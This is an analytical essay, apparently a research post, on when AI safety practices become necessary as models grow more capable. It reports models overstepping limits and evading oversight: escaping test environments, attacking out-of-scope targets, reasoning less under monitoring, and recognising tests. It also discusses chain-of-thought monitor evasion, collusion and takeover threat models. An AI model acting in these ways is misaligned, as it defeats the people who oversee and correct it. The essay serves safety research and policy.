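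The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34 per cent of the article questions, and the model given good examples did so on 9 per cent. The model given bad examples had done worse than the ordinary-text model before post-training, but did better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to correct in post-training. A developer who tested only the base models would have wrongly concluded that the bad examples made the finished model worse.

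Adding the good examples slightly reduced capability. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49 to 45 per cent when the researchers added these documents throughout training, and to 47 per cent when they added them only near the end. The loss varied by benchmark. For example, adding the documents throughout lowered the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 66 to 55 per cent. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each version only once and adding the documents throughout also changed the order of the other text.

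The runs took too much compute to repeat, at about 20,000 hours each on an H100, a specialised AI chip. Testing every combination of five practices would take 32 runs and about 640,000 chip-hours, even for a model this small. Running the full recipe once and then leaving out one practice at a time would take only six runs, but it would miss most interactions between the practices.

This experiment doesn't show that a low rate of misaligned choices requires adding good examples. The safety examples in post-training mostly covered harmful requests from users, while the test covered deception and power-seeking by the model. Post-training aimed at those problems might have worked as well. The models were also too weak for realistic tests of long tasks, and the experiment leaves open how far such results carry over to larger models.

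### Removing cyberattack material

Moonshot tested removing dangerous material on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the removal. The failure rate thus doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still passed most of the test.

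This comparison needed the unfiltered version. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored only 33 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so comparing only the two releases would show hacking ability rising by 48 points after Moonshot removed the material. The likely reason for the rise is that K3.1 Pro had the same base as K3 but much more reinforcement learning, as *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains.

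Other companies' models make poor controls too. On the same hacking test, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 57.1, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. They scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents (42.3 and 41.8), so the skills it measures don't explain the gap on the hacking test. Differences in data, training tasks or effort might, and the scores can't show whether either company removed anything.

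Moonshot's comparison is also limited because it changed two things at once. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from both mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, and the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Separating the effects would take two more training runs, each with only one of these removals. Moonshot says the model kept its general coding skills, but confirming that would also require coding scores for the unfiltered version.

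Outsiders can test K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in early November, but they can't repeat the comparison without the unfiltered version, and publishing that would defeat the purpose of the filtering. Companies also decide which ablations to report. Suppose that 20 companies test a practice that does nothing, and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one finds a benefit is 64 per cent, and if only those that find one publish, readers will see only results that support the practice.

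### A comparison of 32 models

A large comparison of different developers' models can't replace these experiments. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They sent the models harmful requests, many disguised or reworded to get past a refusal, and measured how often the responses were unsafe. The study took 4.6 million calls to the models.

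That number makes the measurements precise but doesn't make the models more comparable. The 13 families come from only nine developers, and one family consists of models by Alibaba and Meta that DeepSeek trained further. The models also date from September 2023 to December 2025. In one comparison, a newer Mistral model's rate of unsafe responses was about 40 percentage points lower than an older one's, but the newer model was also twice as large, and Mistral had had two years to change its training.

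The three safest models all used a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, and all reasoned before answering. Li and colleagues do not attribute their safety to the design, because developers' safety data, methods and effort are "not directly comparable". The same objection applies to reasoning, but they take the ranking as support for its benefits.

In their closer comparisons, the effect of reasoning was more mixed. Ten of the models could answer with or without it. Four of these, tested on one set of requests without the strongest attacks, gave unsafe responses an average of 16.3 per cent of the time with reasoning and 9.3 per cent without it. Most of this gap arose because the researchers also counted unsafe reasoning that led to a safe answer. For answers alone, the rate with reasoning was 10.8 per cent. Under a stronger attack on another set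 of requests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave no unsafe responses with reasoning and 35.2 per cent without it.

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off holds its weights fixed, so differences between developers can't affect the result. But this only tests a way of using the model. The developer has already trained it to reason, and that training may affect its answers even when reasoning is off.

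The study comes closer to an ablation of training when it tests other companies' models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Under one kind of attack, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave unsafe responses 7.9 per cent of the time before this distillation and 58.6 per cent afterwards. The two versions share a starting point, so the extra training explains the increase much better than the network's size or design does. But that training combined several changes, including new reasoning habits and a new mix of examples. Testing whether distillation has to weaken safety would require repeating it with safety examples mixed in.

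### When the observed range is enough

One sound exception in developers' observed practice is enough to show that a choice is optional, without an ablation. An ablation could still measure how much the choice helps.

An ablation, which here means training a model without the choice, is needed if every known developer makes the choice, or if the only apparent exceptions have undisclosed training or weaker models. If the model trained without the choice still achieves the result, the choice is optional at that scale. If it doesn't, the next step is to try the best available substitutes for the choice. It is reasonable to treat the choice as forced for now only after serious attempts with those substitutes have failed.

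For example, a regulator might want to know whether developers must remove cyberattack material from the training data if a model is to code as well as K3.1 Pro but score below 85 per cent on Moonshot's hacking test. A model that did both with the material left in would show that they don't have to. GLM-5.3 doesn't qualify, because it is weaker at coding and Z.ai may have removed such material too. If no other model qualifies, the regulator could ask Moonshot to suppress the unfiltered version's hacking skills through further training, using unlearning, and then repeat the hacking and coding tests.

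## Judging whether a choice will be forced at higher capability

A developer might show that removing cyberattack material is optional for a model as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a regulator's rule would also apply to stronger models that nobody has trained yet. One of those might recover a skill that unlearning had suppressed, which could make removal forced.

Suppose each practice has a capability threshold, t. Below t, developers can get the stated result without the practice, and from t upwards they can't. If a developer gets the result without the practice at today's level, c, then t must be greater than c, but we can't tell by how much. The practice might never become forced.

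### Putting numbers on the threshold

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

Suppose an observer starts with a 30 per cent chance that some practice is never forced, and spreads the other 70 per cent evenly over thresholds from 140 to 220. That puts 0.875 per cent on each point of the index. A developer then gets the result without the practice at 174. This rules out every threshold up to 174, which together had 29.75 per cent, and leaves 70.25 per cent. The chance that the practice becomes forced by some higher level x is now:

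P(forced by x, given success at c) = P(c < t ≤ x) / P(t > c)

This is 12.25/70.25, or about 17 per cent, for the next 14 points, and 40.25/70.25, or about 57 per cent, for 220. The developer's success has lowered the chance that the practice is ever forced only from 70 to 57 per cent.

If a developer also managed without the practice at 188, the chance that it is ever forced would fall to 48 per cent, but the chance that it becomes forced in the next 14 points would rise from 17 to 21 per cent. That chance would rise because the observer still expects any threshold to lie below 220, and a success at 188 narrows the range where it could be.

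These answers depend heavily on the observer's initial beliefs, as four observers who saw the same success at 174 can illustrate.

| Starting beliefs | Forced within the next 14 points | Forced by 220 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% never, the rest from 140 to 220 | 17% | 57% |
| 60% never, the rest from 140 to 220 | 8% | 28% |
| 10% never, the rest from 140 to 220 | 26% | 84% |
| 30% never, the rest from 140 to 300 | 7% | 24% |

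The estimate depends heavily on the prior, and a success at 174 doesn't show which prior was sensible. An observer who wants a better estimate needs evidence about why the practice might become necessary.

Converting points into years adds another uncertainty. At 14 points a year, the record would reach 220 in a little over three years. But Epoch AI found that the rate of progress on the index nearly doubled in April 2024, and it may change again. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, and the record a year later was 20 points higher. At 20 points a year, the first observer's estimate of the chance that the practice becomes forced within a year rises from 17 to 25 per cent.

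A general capability index may also be the wrong scale. A threshold for a cybersecurity practice, for example, is better set by cybersecurity skill. OpenAI has proposed basing shared industry limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

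### When a forced choice becomes optional

The threshold can rise because researchers keep improving the alternatives. Suppose the threshold t for removing virology papers is 170 and the best models are at 174, so removal is forced for them. A year later the best models are at 188, but better unlearning has raised t to 195, so removal is now optional.

Higher capability alone can also make a forced choice optional. Developers who wanted each answer rated for harmlessness had to ask people until models were good enough to judge other models' answers. AI feedback could then replace human comparisons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) similarly predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. If that happens, developers could replace some precautions that seem unavoidable today with ones that stronger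 models make possible.

At higher capability, a result may also become impossible for any developer to get, with or without the practice. The practice is then forced by definition, but so is every other practice, including irrelevant ones. Anyone who extends a claim to higher capability should therefore check that the practice would still help to produce the result.

### Learning from weaker models

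Developers can run an ablation at several levels of capability. Suppose a company wants fewer than 10 per cent of attacks on its model to succeed. It trains models at 132, 146, 160 and 174 on the index without adversarial training, and finds that 1, 2, 4 and 8 per cent of attacks succeed. All four models pass, but the rate doubles every 14 points and at that pace would reach 10 per cent at about 178. A record of only passes and failures would not show this trend. A straight line through the last two results would reach 10 per cent at 181. Either way, the company has four to six months' warning at the index's recent pace. If the rate had been 2 per cent at every level, the company would have had no such reason to expect a threshold nearby.

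Comparing successive released models is cheaper, but developers change many other things between releases. Test scores can also become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. thezvi concludes that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That could be right, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it, but the scores don't show how large any loss is.

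A trend is more trustworthy when researchers know the mechanism behind it. If they know why a practice should become necessary, they know which quantity to measure and have some reason to expect the trend to continue or stop, which they wouldn't get from a curve fitted to four points alone.

In *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the general difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Scientists often study one population, such as rats, to learn about another, such as humans. To justify this, they have to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter, but if they knew that much about humans, they wouldn't need to study rats. Similarly, someone who wants to apply a result from an AI model at 174 to one at 220 has to know that the same things determine whether each model needs the practice. They can't find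 out in the obvious way, by testing the model at 220, because it doesn't exist.

Steel's solution was to compare only the few stages of the process where any important difference would show up. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Because researchers couldn't deliberately poison people to see which animal was the better guide, they used human cells in the laboratory to compare how humans, rats and mice break aflatoxins down and how the products damage DNA. They found that humans are more like rats than mice in these respects.

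Khosrowi (2019) argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that this works less well for predictions. Many people had already been exposed to aflatoxins and developed cancer, so researchers were explaining something that had happened. It is harder to predict whether free mosquito nets will reduce malaria in a place that has never had them. People there might use the nets for fishing, and there is no past data on how they use them because nobody has had one. AI forecasters have the same problem with a model that nobody has trained yet.

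Khosrowi also explains what a numerical forecast has to assume. In a simple case, an intervention's effect is b + g × W, where W is a feature of the population, b is the part of the effect that doesn't depend on W, and g is how much the effect changes with each unit of W. If W is a model's capability, ablations on weaker models can estimate b and g. The forecast is right only if b and g stay the same at higher capability and no new process appears that is missing from the equation.

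Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the process directly, for example by checking whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes. An AI developer can do something similar because pretraining comes before the rest of training. Before training a new base model to use tools, the developer could measure what it can work out without writing anything down. This would test one stage of the process in the model of interest, though it wouldn't show how the finished model will behave. Khosrowi's other suggestion, asking local people how they would use the nets, works less well for AI models. People may misreport their intentions if they have something to gain, and a model that hides its plans might do the same.

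### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Monitoring of written reasoning has both a trend and a proposed mechanism. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates tests in ordinary conditions from adversarial tests, which measure, among other things, how well Astra can control its own chain of thought. A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could also write reasoning that misleads a monitor.

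Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, in reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter its reasoning 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that it was being monitored. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and only used its tools.

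Three models are too few to project far. A straight line through the last two figures would put the next model at 106 per cent, which is impossible. The odds of compliance rose about elevenfold and then eightfold, and another eightfold rise would bring compliance to 93 per cent. But Sol came out in July and Astra in September, so each step is one release, not a fixed amount of time or capability. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that Astra couldn't yet consistently disguise its methods on more complicated problems.

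In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they control one when they have it. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture improved the first ability, and recurrent depth is the kind of change that could also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

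A threshold might exist because the monitor has nothing to read once a model can work out a whole harmful plan without writing any of it down. The threshold would differ between plans, and the monitor would miss simple ones first.

Above that point, keeping the reasoning out of the reward would no longer be enough to catch harmful plans, even if it were still necessary for honest-looking reasoning to be honest. A developer might then need another safeguard, such as monitoring the network's internal activity. OpenAI already does this during training, with detectors that check every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute.

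A model can be harder to monitor without behaving worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol. But if those warnings depended partly on reading the models' reasoning, some of the difference could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

A test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which Financial Express also describes, comes closer to showing a need that grows with capability. The institute gave models simulated cybersecurity tasks and watched whether they attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Sol completed such attacks in 6.3 per cent of runs and Astra in 29.2 per cent, while GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests. Astra's rate fell substantially when the institute spelled out that anything not listed was out of bounds. This is an instruction and not a training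 choice, but it illustrates the pattern. GPT-5.5 had no completed attacks for the instruction to prevent, perhaps because it was better behaved or perhaps because it couldn't complete them.

### Training without live internet access

After its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI cut many of the connections that models in training might use to reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In September, an agent in a training environment that was supposed to be offline still reached an outside chatbot.

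OpenAI paused its most advanced training and had other AI agents look for ways out. They found weaknesses in almost every remaining service. In October, the company resumed training without internet access for frontier models. In *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, Campbell (2026) links this change to a series of incidents.

The stated result is that unreleased models take no unapproved actions online during training. OpenAI's experience is fairly good evidence that its own training system needs isolation to achieve this, because the company first tried the obvious substitute, allowing a few restricted connections, and that failed. It is weaker evidence about other developers, because a company with better-secured services might manage with some connections, and one whose models are worse at hacking might not need to isolate them at all.

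A connection probably becomes unsafe when the model gets good enough at hacking to find a flaw in it. This can happen without any change to the connection, so developers may cross the threshold without making a new decision about internet access. Months without trouble are poor evidence that the connection will be safe for the next model.

OpenAI presents the isolation as temporary. It based the decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and intends to restore access once it considers its safeguards adequate. So even the company that treats isolation as necessary now expects it to become optional later, when its models will presumably be more capable.

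### Thresholds written into safety policies

Several developers have adopted policies that require more safeguards as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. The company doesn't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

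These levels affect how much OpenAI monitors its models. It already required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. After deciding on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity skills, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of tools by Astra. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the monitored models, so a company would have a good reason to skip it if it could do so safely.

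METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies share a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before suitable safeguards, but stresses that each policy takes its own approach. OpenAI has since gone beyond fixed levels. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

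A threshold in a policy is a company's estimate of when a safeguard will be needed, and it can be too low or too high. Suppose a safeguard becomes technically necessary at a capability score of 190. A policy that requires it from 170 will make developers use it before they need it, while one that requires it only from 200 will leave them unprotected between 190 and 200.

Setting the threshold for a safeguard too low is safer than setting it too high, but it hides the level at which the safeguard becomes necessary. If every developer adopts the safeguard at a capability level of 170, outsiders will never see a model at 180 without it, and the safeguard will look forced from 170 upwards. Developers could still find the true threshold by testing a model without the safeguard in an isolated environment, though for the most dangerous capabilities even that test may be too risky.

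OpenAI's leaders proposed in late 2026 that the whole industry share such limits. InfoCom reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross one. The criteria for the first limit would focus on how well developers can monitor their models, because OpenAI found that monitoring gets harder as capability rises. The limits could change as confidence in safety methods grew. Under such a rule, the law might require a safeguard at one level of capability this year and at a higher one in three years.

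### Methods that fail together

Developers who use different safety methods today may still all run into trouble at the same level of capability. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how likely this is by comparing seven AI safety methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail.

They start from defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. If ten methods each have a 10 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is still one in ten. Partial overlap is nearly as bad. If some condition that defeats every method has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of total failure is at least 5 per cent, however many methods a developer adds.

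The table below covers six of the seven methods and five of the conditions. Two of them, training on human feedback and training on AI feedback, are already familiar methods. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a human picks the winner. Representation engineering changes the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

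| Method | Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Early deception by the model | Collusion between models | Judging work is as hard as doing it | Safety training generalises badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| AI feedback | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Weak-to-strong training | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
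| Debate | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Representation engineering | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Scientist AI | Unclear | Not vulnerable | Unclear | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |

The methods in the first three rows, which fit most easily into today's training, share almost all their weaknesses. They are also vulnerable to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. The remaining condition is that developers may be unwilling to make sacrifices for safety. This is hardly a problem for the first three methods, which require little sacrifice, but Dung and Mai consider it the main obstacle to Scientist AI, which they expect to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

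This makes differences between developers less reassuring. If one company relies on human comparisons and another on AI ratings, and both succeed, neither method is forced. But both methods work only if someone or something can judge the model's work. If models begin to produce work that no available judge can assess, both companies will fail, and the practice that becomes forced may be one that neither has tried.

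To apply the threshold numbers, suppose five developers train without some practice, each using a different recipe that has a 17 per cent chance of failing in the next 14 points. The chance that all five fail is about one in 7,000 if the failures are independent, but 17 per cent if the recipes share the same weakness.

Dung and Mai recommend more research on methods that fail in different conditions. They rate debate and representation engineering as the best affordable pair because each covers most of the other's weaknesses, although both could fail if safety training generalises badly. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, so that developers can switch if a problem such as resistance to shutdown becomes serious. A developer with a tested alternative ready doesn't need to know exactly what level of capability would make the switch necessary.

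Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Some of the overlap comes from how broadly they describe the conditions. "Safety training generalises badly" covers so many kinds of failure that most methods were bound to be vulnerable to it. They are also inconsistent about a seventh method, iterated amplification, in which people break a hard task into easier ones for weaker models and then train a stronger model on the combined result. They list it as safe from deception and collusion in their table but describe it as prone to both in the text.

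Safeguards of very different kinds may share fewer weaknesses than these training methods do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's ability to judge the model's answers. But a model that is very good at hacking might defeat both the sandbox and the monitoring software, and if AI models run most of the security, they might collude. Higher capability can therefore give different safeguards a shared weakness that they didn't have before.

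### Is there a critical step?

People who accept all of this still disagree about whether developers will discover new needs in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers won't discover the most important one in time. In their view, developers can test their methods only before an AI is able to overpower humanity, but the methods have to work on the first attempt after that point, because nobody would be left in a position to correct a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch.

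Their argument is strongest on what the tests can measure. A model that would never turn against people and a model that would do so only if it expected to succeed may behave identically as long as success is impossible. If so, a thousand good results with weaker models would be equally likely in both cases, and so would be no evidence about which kind of model the developers had. Steel's method also has trouble with this difference between the two periods, because no earlier model had a real chance of winning. Evidence that newer models recognise tests more often makes this worry more concrete.

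The case for iteration is that capability grows in steps small enough for developers to see a problem in a mild form first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, describes giving a few staff access to a model that could work on a problem for a long time. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, and improved the model's training and monitoring. It then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that those they missed were all low in severity.

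On this view, developers need to notice when they are near the threshold, while failures still do little harm, and fix the problem before training a much stronger model. They don't need to know in advance where the threshold is. Each generation of models can also help make the next one safe. Monitoring is a good example of early warning, since OpenAI measured a decline and identified likely causes while its monitors could still catch a good deal.

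The replay is limited evidence, however, because OpenAI tested the new safeguards on the kind of failure that had prompted them. It doesn't show whether they also catch failures that nobody has seen yet, which matters more. OpenAI's experience with internet access also fits both views. The company found and corrected its mistakes, which supports the case for iteration, but it found them because models had already escaped, and its first correction failed.

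The laboratories' leaders also don't treat iteration as sure to work. Pachocki told reporters at Astra's launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment", according to Bensinger. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, think even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

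It would favour Yudkowsky and Soares if a safeguard worked in every test for several generations of models, with no measured decline, and then failed completely in the next. The evidence would be especially strong if researchers found that the earlier models had behaved well only because they recognised the tests. Such a failure could happen in a model too weak to do lasting harm, so people could learn from it.

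Successful forecasts would strengthen the case for iteration most. A developer could use only results from weaker models to predict publicly which safeguard will stop being enough, and at what level of capability. If several such forecasts came true, and the repairs also worked on later models they weren't designed for, that would be good evidence that needs appear gradually.

How strongly past warnings support iteration depends on what the other side expected. Suppose supporters of iteration expect 90 per cent of new needs to come with a clear warning, and believers in a critical step expect only 50 per cent. Five warnings in a row would then favour iteration by a factor of (0.9 ÷ 0.5)⁵, or about 19. But Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with one final step. Someone who holds their view could also expect 90 per cent of the earlier needs to come with a warning, in which case the five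 warnings would favour neither side.

Developers can act without settling the dispute if they ask whether they could recover from finding a threshold by crossing it. If a model starts helping some users write malware, its developer can usually withdraw it, repair it and learn from the mistake. But if a model can overpower the people who would repair it, the developer may not get a second attempt. A developer who takes that possibility seriously has to adopt the relevant practices while they still look optional because other companies are succeeding without them.
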